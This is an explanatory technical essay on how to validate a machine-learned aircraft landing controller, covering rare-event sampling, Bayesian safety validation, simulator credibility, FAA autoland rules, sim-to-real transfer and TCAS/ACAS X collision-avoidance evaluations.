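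Algorithms that search for a good proposal distribution by moving it step by step towards the failures they have found can miss other failure regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a two-variable test problem with three failure regions, where an existing adaptive method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The paper's remedy is a proposal with heavier tails, which draws more samples far from the failures already found. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025), whose test cases include an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system, illustrates a less serious problem. A single broad proposal that spans two separate failure regions draws many of its samples from the gap between them. Katz and colleagues point out that estimates of this kind give no guarantee, because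 they do not enumerate every scenario.

Real wind is a sequence of gusts, which makes the weights harder to control. Suppose a 45-second landing has one independent gust per second, and the proposal strengthens each by half a standard deviation. The weight of a landing is then the product of 45 ratios, and the standard deviation of its logarithm is about 3.4. A landing whose log-weight is one standard deviation above the typical value counts about 29 times as much as a typical landing, so a handful of landings may largely determine the estimate. A safety case that relies on importance sampling should therefore report the largest weights along with the result.

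### Bayesian safety validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that searches for the failure regions and estimates their probability at the same time. The paper applies it to the neural runway detector that Durand and colleagues used as their certification example. The detector marks the corners of the runway in images from a forward-facing camera. A failure is an image in which it misses the runway.

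The team described each image by two numbers, the angle of the approach path and the distance to the runway. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the image for any chosen pair. An operational model specified how likely each pair was in service, with angles clustered around 3 degrees and distances more likely close to the runway. The method then works in a loop:

1. It fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts from the results so far whether the detector will fail at any angle and distance, and how uncertain that prediction is. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby points tend to behave alike.
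2. It chooses three new points. One is where the surrogate is most uncertain, one is on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one is a random draw from the predicted failure region. Each choice favours conditions that are likely in service, although for the first two this preference fades as the search continues.
3. It generates the three images, runs the detector on them and adds the results to the data.
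4. After the last round, it applies the surrogate to a fine grid of 500 by 500 points and adds up the operational probability of those where it predicts failure.

In 333 rounds, the team ran the detector 999 times and found 571 failures. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, and it had settled after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 runs, too few for an accurate estimate. It would have needed about 17,000 runs to reduce the error to 10%.

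The final estimate comes from the surrogate, so it can only be as accurate as the surrogate's map of the failures. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method came within 1% of the true probability after 999 runs. On another problem, with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 runs, choosing only points on the predicted boundary gave an error of 94%, while using all three kinds of point gave 3.6%. Boundary points alone were not enough because refining a boundary already found does not help find a second one, as with the upward and downward gusts.

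The estimate also depends heavily on the operational model, as Moss and colleagues emphasise. The two accounts of the runway detector both give 5.8 in 1,000, but Durand and colleagues stopped their run after 33 rounds instead of 333 and made different assumptions about how angles and distances vary in service. Different operational models would normally give different estimates, so one of the descriptions is probably inaccurate. A safety case would have to record exactly which model and which run produced each figure.

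Either way, the detector missed its notional requirement of one failure in 10,000 approaches by a factor of 58. Durand and colleagues illustrated how a developer could use the surrogate's map of the failures, for example by switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway. The points chosen by the search could also serve as a short list for flight tests, which would check both the simulator and the predicted boundary.

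The method suits a problem of this size, but the cargo aircraft's landing controller has ten parameters even without gust sequences, and a grid with 500 points along each of ten axes would have about 10²⁷ points. For larger problems, Moss and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with adaptive importance sampling. They also tested a version for systems that can succeed or fail under identical conditions, as a landing in random turbulence can. In a simple navigation task with a single parameter, it found failures in about 9% of runs, against 0.04% for plain sampling. The landing controller's failure probability limit is 200,000 times lower than that task's 0.04%, and a search across ten or more dimensions could easily miss a failure region that small.

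## Whether simulator results hold for the real aircraft

A billion simulated landings without a loss of control establish a failure rate for the simulated aircraft. To apply that rate to the real aircraft, the developer needs premise 4 of the safety case, that the simulator predicts how the real aircraft behaves.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

Engineers check a simulator in three ways. Verification establishes that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation establishes how well those equations match the aircraft. Uncertainty quantification estimates how large the remaining error may be.

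To verify the simulator of the invented cargo aircraft, engineers might simulate a fall through still air, compare the result with the exact textbook solution, and repeat with half the time step. With fourth-order Runge-Kutta, a common integration method, the error should shrink about sixteenfold each time the step halves. If the error only halves, the code probably has a mistake. A simulator with the wrong drag coefficient would still pass, because it would accurately solve equations that don't match the aircraft.

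To validate the simulator, the team flies the real aircraft, moves the elevator in a set pattern and records how the nose responds. It then feeds the same elevator movements and the measured wind into the simulator and compares the two responses over time. Engineers normally use some flights to adjust the simulator's constants. The simulator will roughly match those flights afterwards because its constants were chosen to fit them, so only flights not used for this count as validation.

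Some error always remains in a simulation. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 sources of uncertainty for one modest change to an airliner, an antenna cover on top of the fuselage. Some are unknown inputs, such as the air pressure inside the cover. Others are numerical, such as the error from passing pressures between an airflow program and a structural one. One of the most important is model-form uncertainty, which arises when the equations do not describe what the air does.

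Developers also need to separate chance variation from ignorance. Gusts differ from one landing to the next, so developers can average over them. The rudder's strength stays the same, but engineers do not know it exactly. Suppose the real rudder is equally likely to be as strong as modelled or 10% weaker, and the controller loses control once in 10 million landings with the weaker rudder and never with the stronger one. The average, one in 20 million, is wrong in either case, so a reviewer needs to see the worse figure.

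A simulator can match every recorded flight and still leave out something important, so Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) treat accuracy and fidelity separately in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, their paper on a simulated copy of British airspace. Accuracy is how closely the output matches recorded data. Fidelity covers whether the simulator includes every relevant component, in enough detail, without breaking physical laws. A landing simulator with no model of rain could be accurate on 100 dry flights and still have poor fidelity. Keane and colleagues are writing an assurance case for the simulator itself, with its own claims and evidence, but do not yet claim to have assured it.

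The hardest property to establish for certification is what Bekemeyer and colleagues call predictive capability, a model's ability to forecast behaviour, and the uncertainty in that forecast, in conditions where nobody has validated the model. Developers want simulation mainly for those conditions, because flight tests already cover the others.

### How aviation judges a simulator

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the debris used to calibrate the program. Crater predicted deep damage to the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because they believed the program overestimated damage. The 2016 edition of the standard lists eight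 factors for scoring a simulation, including verification, validation and the quality of its input data. The standard sets out only what a team must accomplish, so NASA also publishes a handbook of methods.

The corresponding practice in aircraft certification is certification by analysis, in which developers replace some flight or ground tests with calculation or simulation and have to show that the result is as safe as if they had done the tests. *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, 2021) describes the work involved. The developer keeps track of which versions of the model and the aircraft each result belongs to, verifies the model, checks that staff applied it correctly and validates it. The developer then justifies relying on the model despite its remaining errors and assesses whether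 it applies to the rule in question.

*A Guide for Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, which NASA sponsored in the same year, included a programme for developing uncertainty quantification. In a 2022 Aerospace America feature by Keith Button, Juan Alonso, a Stanford professor and co-author of the guide, said this was needed because predictions for many certification conditions were not accurate enough to replace flight tests, and nobody knew their margin of error. In 2024, *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, by Schaefer, Bekemeyer and colleagues, still described only limited early adoption.

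Certifying antenna covers is one of the established uses of simulation. Manufacturers have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s. According to Bekemeyer and colleagues, European and US regulators accept airflow calculations as evidence that adding a cover to an already certified aircraft does not cause vibration. EASA expects the calculation to solve the full Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of a viscous fluid, with a robust model of turbulence. The aircraft has already passed its flight tests, so the calculation only has to account for a small change.

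European researchers in the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation project have written guidance for helicopters and tiltrotors. They separate the conditions in which flight data confirm the model (the domain of validation) from those in which the developer wants to use it without such data (the domain of extrapolation). The model's physical assumptions should hold in both. If the cargo aircraft had flown in crosswinds of up to 15 knots and its developer wanted to use simulator results as evidence at 20, the range from 15 to 20 knots would be extrapolation. A stalled wing might violate the physical assumptions, because many flight models assume that air follows the wing's surface. The more an applicant relies on simulation in place of flight tests, the more evidence the guidance requires.

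In Germany, DLR's *Simulation Based Certification* project aims to develop simulation methods to the point where regulators accept them as proof. Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Markus Fischer, who oversees DLR's aeronautics research, described the approach as still in the future. His researchers had tried it on the flaps of an Airbus A320 with certification authorities on the team, and the predictions agreed with existing test results. "At the beginning, you have to test more to gain trust," he said. A company that adopts simulation to reduce flight testing might therefore see no reduction on its first aircraft.

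### Credit for simulated automatic landings

The closest real case to the invented landing controller is automatic landing in fog. Airliners have landed themselves for decades using hand-written control laws, and their makers demonstrate much of the performance by simulation. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* contains the current US conditions. It is an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply with the rules.

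The applicant must show that the outer landing gear has at most a one-in-a-million chance of touching down more than 70 feet from the centreline. The same limit applies to touching down more than 2,700 feet beyond the start of the runway, and to landing hard enough to reach the structural limit load. For a dangerous bank angle, the limit is one in 10 million. Nobody could show this with real landings alone, so applicants typically run very large numbers of simulated landings much faster than real time.

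The FAA attaches several conditions to this credit:

- The simulated landings must vary the wind, turbulence, weight, balance, approach speed, runway slope and radio guidance, each according to its expected distribution.
- The FAA reviews each simulator individually. The review covers the source of the aerodynamic data, the model of ground effect (the cushion of air under a wing near the ground), the turbulence model and the terrain before the runway.
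- The applicant can demonstrate the simulator's fidelity by matching its output over time to recordings from flight tests.
- The flight tests should include at least four landings in winds of at least 80% of the simulated limit, and the applicant must make its best effort to reach the full limit. Typical limits are a 25-knot headwind, a 15-knot crosswind and a 10-knot tailwind.
- The applicant can't lower the calculated risk by arguing that pilots will seldom use the system.

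The FAA also restricts extrapolation to high airports, where the thinner air makes an aircraft land faster. After about 10 to 15 instrumented landings at one elevation, the applicant may use a validated simulation to claim a higher one, up to a fixed limit:

| Elevation of the test airport (feet) | Highest elevation the applicant may claim (feet) | Credit from simulation (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
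| 3,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| 5,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 11,000 | 11,000 | None |

These conditions do not amount to statistical proof. If four landings all matched the simulator, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of landings that do not match would still be 53%. Even 100 landings cannot settle a one-in-a-million claim, because the probability of a rare outcome depends heavily on the spread of the distribution. Suppose the simulated sink rate at touchdown follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2.5 feet per second and a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance of exceeding a limit of 10 feet per second, five standard deviations above the mean, is then about 0.3 in a million. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger, the chance is 2.7 in a million, and the system fails the requirement. A hundred test landings determine the standard deviation only to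 within about 14%. For a limit six standard deviations away, where the chance is about one in a billion, the same 10% error raises the probability 25-fold.

The FAA's acceptance of such a claim therefore depends on knowledge from outside the sample. Engineers understand how an aircraft responds to its controls during a normal approach, and they wrote the control law themselves. The cargo aircraft has a learned controller, and its limit for loss of control is 500 times stricter than one in a million, so the same conditions would support its claim much less well.

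### A bound on the real failure probability

It is possible to calculate how much flight tests can establish without that physical knowledge. Suppose the developer makes a series of real test landings and replays each one in the simulator with the same wind, weight and faults. Call it a mismatch when the two landings have different outcomes. Whenever the real landing fails, either the simulated landing failed too or the pair is a mismatch. Therefore

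P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(mismatch)

Statisticians write the general form with the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

d = max over events A of |P_real(A) − P_sim(A)|

If d is the total variation distance between real and simulated landings, meaning the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event, then P_real(failure) ≤ P_sim(failure) + d. The probability that a real landing and its paired simulated landing don't match is at least d, however the developer pairs them, so an upper limit on that probability is also an upper limit on d.

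If 500 test landings produce no mismatch, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the mismatch probability. The bound on the real failure probability is then also about 0.6%, even if the simulated aircraft never fails. That is 3 million times the cargo aircraft's limit of two in a billion. To reduce the mismatch bound to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion real landings, twice as many as it would take to show without a simulator that the aircraft meets the limit.

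Changing the definition of "outcome" does not solve this problem. If the only outcomes are "lost control" and "did not", 500 routine landings will match, but we will learn little about the simulator from them. Including the touchdown point to the nearest metre would make almost every pair a mismatch and push the bound close to 100%.

### Whether the bound is too pessimistic

This bound is a worst case because it treats every mismatch as a crash that the simulator failed to predict, whereas most real mismatches are harmless, such as a touchdown three metres further along the runway. But if up to 0.6% of landings could be mismatches, the limit of two in a billion allows only one mismatch in 3 million to be a crash that the simulator missed. The 500 landings contained no mismatches, so they provide no evidence on that proportion.

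The worst case can also arise without an unusual coincidence. Suppose heavy rain makes the cargo aircraft's height sensor read 30 feet too high in one landing in 1,000, so that the controller raises the nose too late and the aircraft hits the runway. If the simulator has no rain, its failure probability is zero and the real one is one in 1,000. All of the distance between the simulator and reality then comes from crashes, so the difference in failure probability equals the bound. There is a 61% chance that the sensor error would not occur in 500 test landings.

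The developer can get a tighter bound by splitting the landings into scenario classes, because each class contributes at most its exposure rate times its own mismatch probability. An engine failure combined with strong gusts might occur in one landing in 10 million. Five hundred matching test flights in those conditions would limit the undetected contribution to six in 10 billion, less than a third of the allowance. Engine failure alone occurs in about two of every 100,000 landings, so 500 flights would only limit its contribution to 1.2 in 10 million, 60 times the whole allowance. Real flights are therefore statistically most useful for the rarest combinations, which a test team would be least willing to fly 500 times.

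Safety margins are a stronger answer. The inequality also holds in this form, where δ is a chosen margin:

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated landing comes within δ of failure) + P(real and simulated landings differ by more than δ)

Suppose the landing gear breaks at a sink rate of 10 feet per second, no simulated landing exceeds 6, and the real and simulated sink rates differ by less than 1 in all 500 test landings. For the gear to break in a real landing that was safe in simulation, the two rates would have to differ by at least 4 feet per second, more than four times the largest difference measured. The test landings alone cannot rule out a difference that large in up to 0.6% of landings. Engineers need a physical argument to rule it out, for example that ground effect and engine response together cannot add 4 feet per second, even at the most extreme values consistent with measurements.

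Engineers also model the aircraft conservatively, simulating a weaker rudder, slower engines and stronger gusts than they have measured, so that the real aircraft should do better. This works if they know which direction of error is worse. They usually do for a hand-written control law, because they can analyse its equations. A network might cope well with slow engines and badly with fast ones if most of its training flights had slow ones, so its developer has to test errors in both directions and in combination. A claim of one in a billion depends much more on arguments about physics, margins and pessimistic assumptions than on the number of matching flights.

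### Stall, ice and damage

Physical arguments are weakest in the conditions that cause accidents. In normal flight, the air follows the surface of the wing, and the forces change smoothly with angle and speed. Near a stall, the flow separates from the wing and becomes unsteady, and small differences in shape have large effects. The forces may also depend on what happened a moment earlier, because the flow over a stalled wing often reattaches only at a lower angle than the one at which the wing stalled.

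Alonso told Button that the most common type of airflow calculation, which replaces turbulence with averages, predicted a maximum lift 10% to 15% different from that of a more detailed method. Stall speed varies with the inverse square root of maximum lift, so if the real maximum were 10% to 15% lower than predicted, the aircraft would stall at a speed 5% to 8% higher. An airliner normally approaches at 1.23 times its stall speed, so its margin above stall would fall from 23% to between 13% and 17%.

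Better aerodynamic calculations take a lot of computing time. In 2022, the averaged method took two to four hours on 500 processor cores for one aircraft in level cruise, and the detailed one took about ten times longer. For a manoeuvre at the limits of what an aircraft can do, the detailed method needed 10,000 to 100,000 cores. Faster chips have since reduced the computing time, but a simulator that completes a landing in a second still has to look up aerodynamic forces in tables prepared from earlier calculations, wind-tunnel tests and flights.

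Few measurements exist for dangerous flight conditions because collecting them is risky. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 on a test flight in Roswell, New Mexico, lifted a few feet off the runway and rolled to the right when the outer part of its wing stalled. All four people aboard died. Gulfstream had overestimated the angle at which the wing would stall close to the ground. The NTSB found that the company had not checked its take-off speeds with a simulation or other analysis of the aircraft's motion, which could have shown that the target speed was unattainable. Even an imprecise simulation can prevent accidents if engineers use it to look for danger and do not treat a good result as proof of safety.

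Ice adds roughness and changes the wing's shape in ways that depend on temperature, droplet size and time. The cargo aircraft's developer excluded icing from the operational design domain, so the remaining risk is a wrong forecast. Damage is harder to exclude and can take any shape. Bekemeyer and colleagues leave low-probability events such as bird strikes out of their list of uncertainties because engineers normally account for them with safety factors or physical tests.

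Wake turbulence is easier to measure. Military Aerospace's *DLR conducts flight tests of wake vortex avoidance system using research aircraft* (2026) describes five flights in which a DLR aircraft flew into the rotating air behind other aircraft 120 times to check a model that predicts where the vortices go. The predictions agreed qualitatively with the flights, but the quantitative comparison was still to come. The pilots could find the vortices safely only when condensation trails made them visible, which usually happens at high altitude. A landing aircraft meets vortices near the ground, where they behave differently, so the flights do little to validate the cargo aircraft's simulator.

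### How training exploits simulator errors

A hand-written control law can perform worse on the real aircraft than in simulation because the simulator has errors. With a learned controller, training can also favour behaviour that scores well in the simulator only because of those errors.

Let J_sim be the average reward that a controller earns in the simulator, J_real what it would earn on the real aircraft, and e the difference:

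J_sim = J_real + e

Training selects controllers with a high J_sim, so it favours good real performance (a high J_real) and simulator error that flatters the controller (a high e). Suppose 1,000 candidate controllers are equally good in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The controller with the best simulated score will look about 32 points better than it is. Training compares far more than 1,000 candidates and adjusts each one towards a higher score, which gives it more opportunity to find errors that raise the score.

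In the invented example, suppose the simulated elevator moves instantly, while the real one lags by a tenth of a second. The network might learn to hold the aircraft steady by reversing the elevator 25 times a second. On the real aircraft, each correction would arrive after the motion it was meant to cancel, and the oscillation could grow until the aircraft hit the runway. A billion test landings in the training simulator would all succeed, because the missing lag that led the network to learn this behaviour also hides the danger.

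Ordinary validation could also miss the elevator lag. If the developer had compared the simulator with 500 landings by the previous autopilot, the lag would hardly have shown, because that autopilot would have moved the elevator gently every time. The simulator would have matched the aircraft, but only for the commands the old autopilot gave. The developer therefore needs to compare the simulator with flights by the learned controller, and to repeat the comparison after major retraining.

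Engineers commonly add a reward penalty for rapid control movements, which discourages the network from exploiting simulated actuators that respond instantly. Such penalties only work for simulator errors that someone has already suspected.

### Second simulators, randomised physics and real hardware

The most direct protection against simulator errors is to test the controller in a simulator it has never trained in. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette et al., 2026) uses simple textbook equations for initial training and then more detailed physics that engineers have checked against spacecraft data. A network that exploits an error in the first simulator should do noticeably worse in the second.

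The effectiveness of checking the controller in a second simulator depends on how much the two simulators differ. If both take their aerodynamic forces from the same wind-tunnel tables, they share the errors in those tables, much as separately written programs can fail together. For the cargo aircraft, a separate team could write the verification simulator using other data sources. The developer should also not use results from the verification simulator for training, because that would make it a second training simulator.

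Domain randomisation also helps. If measurements place the delay of the real engines between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, the developer can train and test the network with delays across that range. An exploit that works at only one value then no longer helps the network. The safety claim also covers every aircraft in the range, so the developer only has to show that the real one falls inside it. But randomising a number does not add an effect that the simulator lacks. If the real delay changes with airspeed and the simulated delay does not, no fixed delay describes the aircraft. A network trained on very wide ranges may also fly too cautiously, because it must handle every possible aircraft.

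Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser (2024), in *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS*, found that popular small-drone simulators offered only steady wind or statistical turbulence, without the effect of buildings and terrain on the air. Randomising the strength of a steady wind would not produce the swirling air behind a hangar. The simulators also left out changes in satellite positioning and radio interference.

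Putting real equipment into the simulation removes some of the assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues move through several stages, each with criteria for going on to the next:

| Test | What is real | What is still simulated | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second simulator | Nothing | Everything, with different equations | Behaviour that depends on the training simulator |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | Sensors, actuators, vehicle and surroundings | Late or altered commands |
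| Hardware in the loop | The flight computer, control board and actuators, sometimes sensors | The vehicle's motion and surroundings | Slow actuators, or actuators that reach their limits |
| Flight | Everything | Nothing | Any error that matters in the conditions flown |

Hobbs and colleagues insist on closed-loop tests, in which each command changes what the controller receives next. Spacecraft engineers often play prerecorded data into the flight computer instead, which checks the timing but can't show an oscillation building up. A hardware test with the real elevator actuator would expose the tenth-of-a-second lag in the invented example, but not a wrong ground-effect model, because the air would still be simulated. Hobbs and colleagues had not yet added faulty sensors or actuators to their hardware tests, and a landing controller would need those tests most.

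Agrawal and colleagues recommend running each test at the lowest level of fidelity first, because a failure there is safer and cheaper. But this order does not make low-fidelity results evidence of how the controller will behave at higher fidelity. If a controller passes a million software runs and ten hardware runs, only the ten hardware runs are evidence about its actuators.

### Flights that compared simulation with reality

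The F-15B programme of NASA and Boeing provided an early comparison of simulation with flight. In its first phase, according to Emami and colleagues, neural networks estimated how the aircraft responded to its controls. Simulations of a control system using those estimates looked promising, but in that phase's flights the system never made full use of the estimates. The rolling oscillations appeared only in later flights, when the networks affected the controls. NASA started a new project in 2009, partly because adaptive controllers had behaved unpredictably in unexpected conditions.

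The best-known full-size comparison comes from the X-62A, the US Air Force's modified F-16. In December 2022, machine-learning agents trained in simulation flew it for more than 17 hours. DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. By September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, and the agents had flown mock combat against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were aboard but did not have to take over during the combat. Even if all 21 flights had been trouble-free and used identical software, they would show with 95% confidence only that the problem rate was below about 13% per flight, and this software kept changing.

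The Cessna Citation trials by Delft University of Technology and its partners provide hardly any evidence about whether a simulation-trained network transfers to the real aircraft, because the controller in those trials learned in flight. It succeeded in its last eleven trials, which puts an upper bound of about 24% on its failure rate per trial, at 95% confidence.

Drone racing provides harder tests because the drones fly close to their physical limits and crashes are cheap. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They trained it in simulation, then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight and measured how the drone's motion and its camera-based position estimates differed from the simulator's. They added those differences to the simulator as random corrections and continued training. Of Swift's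 ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with the opponent and two from being slower.

Swift is good evidence that a small amount of real data can correct a simulator for one vehicle on one track. But the controller trained in the corrected simulator still hit a gate in about one race in six, which is far from the reliability a safety case needs. Swift was also not trained to continue after a crash, which human pilots could do if their drone still worked.

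Results from 2025 covered a wider range of conditions. In April, a drone from Delft beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, reaching 95.8 kilometres per hour with a single forward-facing camera and a network that commanded the motors directly. The same year, the PX4 neural controller's flights showed a discrepancy in motor commands that a developer comparing only flight paths would have missed, even though training can exploit errors in motor response.

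In 2026, papers on the Crazyflie quadcopter and the fixed-wing interceptor reported two more successful transfers. Hobbs and colleagues took a learned attitude controller, which points a satellite in a chosen direction, from simulation through processor and hardware tests to orbit. They say researchers probably start with attitude control because it has fewer dimensions than steering a spacecraft's path and mistakes are less dangerous. They also expect some transfers to fail, and when that happens, engineers add the missing physics to the simulator and retrain the controller.

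## Collision avoidance: approval based on simulated encounters

Aviation authorities have already approved collision avoidance systems on evidence that comes mostly from simulation. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and regulators have accepted a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Engineers tested both on simulated encounters between aircraft, up to tens of millions at a time. This is the best precedent available to the developer of a learned controller, but it is limited because neither system is a trained neural network and the airliner versions only advise a pilot.

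### How TCAS and ACAS X choose an advisory

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their identity and altitude. It first issues a traffic alert to draw the crew's attention to another aircraft. If a collision looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory such as "climb" or "descend", typically 20 to 40 seconds before the aircraft would meet. International rules require TCAS on aircraft that have more than 19 seats or weigh more than 5,700 kilograms.

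TCAS follows fixed rules. As Katz and colleagues explain, it extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance fall below set thresholds. It then calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended after a five-second delay, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. Finally, it picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that provides enough separation. If 400 feet is enough and levelling off would not achieve it, TCAS might advise a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. Many more rules cover special cases, and engineers find it hard to predict how changing one will affect the rest.

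ACAS X chooses advisories using a table that a computer fills in before flight. In the airliner version, ACAS Xa, the table describes each situation by the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It gives the expected penalty for every possible advisory in that situation, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest. Engineers set a large penalty for a collision and small penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They also write a probability model of how the other aircraft may manoeuvre and how long pilots take to respond.

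The computer fills the table by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of closest approach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1,000 for a near collision and 1 for an advisory. Ten seconds before closest approach, the aircraft are at almost the same height. Without an advisory, they have a 50% chance of passing too close, so the expected penalty is 500. With "climb", the chance falls to 10% and the expected penalty is 1 + 100 = 101. Ten seconds earlier, the aircraft are further apart and have only a 0.5% chance of drifting into that situation. The expected penalty for waiting is then 0.005 × 101, or about 0.5, which is less than the penalty for an advisory, so the system issues no advisory. If the chance were 5%, the expected penalty for waiting would be about 5 and the system would alert.

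This resembles reinforcement learning, which also maximises a score over a simulated future, but here the probability model is fully specified, so the computer can calculate the best advisory for every entry without trial and error. In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stroeve (2023), of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), notes that engineers revised the costs repeatedly after looking at simulated results, so the final table depends on the encounters they simulated and on their judgement. An inspector can look up any entry in the table, which nobody can do with a network's weights. However, researchers have also compressed the tables of the unmanned version, ACAS Xu, into neural networks.

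### From radar records to a risk ratio

Evaluations of both systems count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues estimate that less than 10% of these events are actual collisions. Counting near collisions allows the simulation to treat each aircraft as a point instead of modelling its shape.

The method has six steps:

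1. Engineers search months of radar records for pairs of aircraft that came close to each other.
2. They extract each pair's speeds, altitudes, climb rates, turns and miss distances. Some of the recorded aircraft were already obeying a TCAS advisory. The team that built the current European model, described by Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues (2022) in *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe*, removed the effect of those advisories.
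3. They fit an encounter model, a probability model of how aircraft behave near each other. It often consists of two Bayesian networks, which record how variables depend on one another, for example that higher aircraft tend to fly faster. One network generates the starting state, and the other generates the changes in speed, turn and climb from one time step to the next.
4. They sample as many new encounters as they need.
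5. They simulate each encounter without a collision-avoidance system, with the old system and with the new one. A model pilot responds to each advisory, usually after five seconds and with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity.
6. They calculate the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A risk ratio of 10% means that the risk with the system is a tenth of the risk without it. Part of that tenth is unresolved risk, from near collisions the system failed to prevent. The rest is induced risk, from near collisions that would not have happened without the system.

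A simulated encounter lasts about a minute, which is long enough because a collision-avoidance system does nothing for most of a flight. Stroeve cites an estimate of one resolution advisory per 7,259 flight hours in the busiest European airspace.

### The study of TCAS version 7.1

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, tested an update with two changes, the first of which addressed TCAS's failure to reverse some advisories. European simulations in early 2000 had shown that version 7.0 could fail to switch from "climb" to "descend" when an encounter went wrong. The problem was still not fixed in July 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed air traffic control instead of TCAS. TCAS did not reverse its advisory to the other crew, and a reversal might have prevented the collision.

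The second change in TCAS version 7.1 replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had done the opposite of what the original instruction required.

The team, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used an encounter model built from nine months of US radar data, which contained over 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. The team sampled 500,000 new encounters, using importance sampling so that roughly 45% of them would have been near collisions without TCAS, compared with 0.3% in the model.

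| Situation | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio, version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both crews respond | 1.61% | 1.59% |
| Both aircraft have TCAS and one crew ignores it | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% |

The update from version 7.0 reduced the risk by only 1% to 2.5%, whereas one crew ignoring TCAS multiplies it by six. The study could detect such small improvements because both versions were tested on the same encounters, so only the encounters with different outcomes affected the comparison. When one crew ignores TCAS, the update would prevent about 187 near collisions per billion flight hours and cause about 6 that version 7.0 would have avoided.

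The encounter model contains only two aircraft, so it could not show whether levelling off would send an aircraft towards a third one. To find out, Espindle and colleagues replayed real encounters recorded near Boston, starting with 518 in which TCAS had given the old instruction. The simulator issued no advisory in about half of these, and it reproduced only about a quarter of the original advisories with the right type and timing. They expected to reproduce more by adding small variations to the smoothed radar tracks.

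Only 28 of the replays tested the new instruction. They involved 49 other aircraft nearby, and the update caused no advisory against any of them. By the rule of three, zero in 49 is still consistent with a rate of up to about 6%. The poor match also matters for simulator validation. A risk ratio can be right on average even if individual encounters replay incorrectly, but only if the errors do not favour one version.

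### Different encounter rates in Europe and the United States

Espindle and colleagues compared their results with those from an earlier European encounter model. Encounters were about seven times as frequent in the US data (one every 61 flight hours) as in the European data (one every 432). The chance that an encounter would become a near collision without TCAS was almost the same in both, at about 0.3%.

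The table shows how this affects the results. Multiplying the risk ratios from the two models by the encounter rates gives the number of near collisions that remain. The European figures come from an earlier evaluation, which included the reversal change but not the new instruction.

| Situation | US risk ratio | European risk ratio | US near collisions per million flight hours | European near collisions per million flight hours |
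|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aircraft has TCAS | 100% | 100% | 51 | 6.4 |
| Both have TCAS, both crews respond | 1.59% | 2.0% | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| Both have TCAS, one crew ignores it | 9.61% | 20.2% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% | 6.4 | 1.4 |

TCAS removes a larger share of the collision risk in the US model than in the European one, but the remaining risk is four to six times higher in the US. Comparing only the risk ratios would therefore wrongly suggest that aircraft are less likely to collide there.

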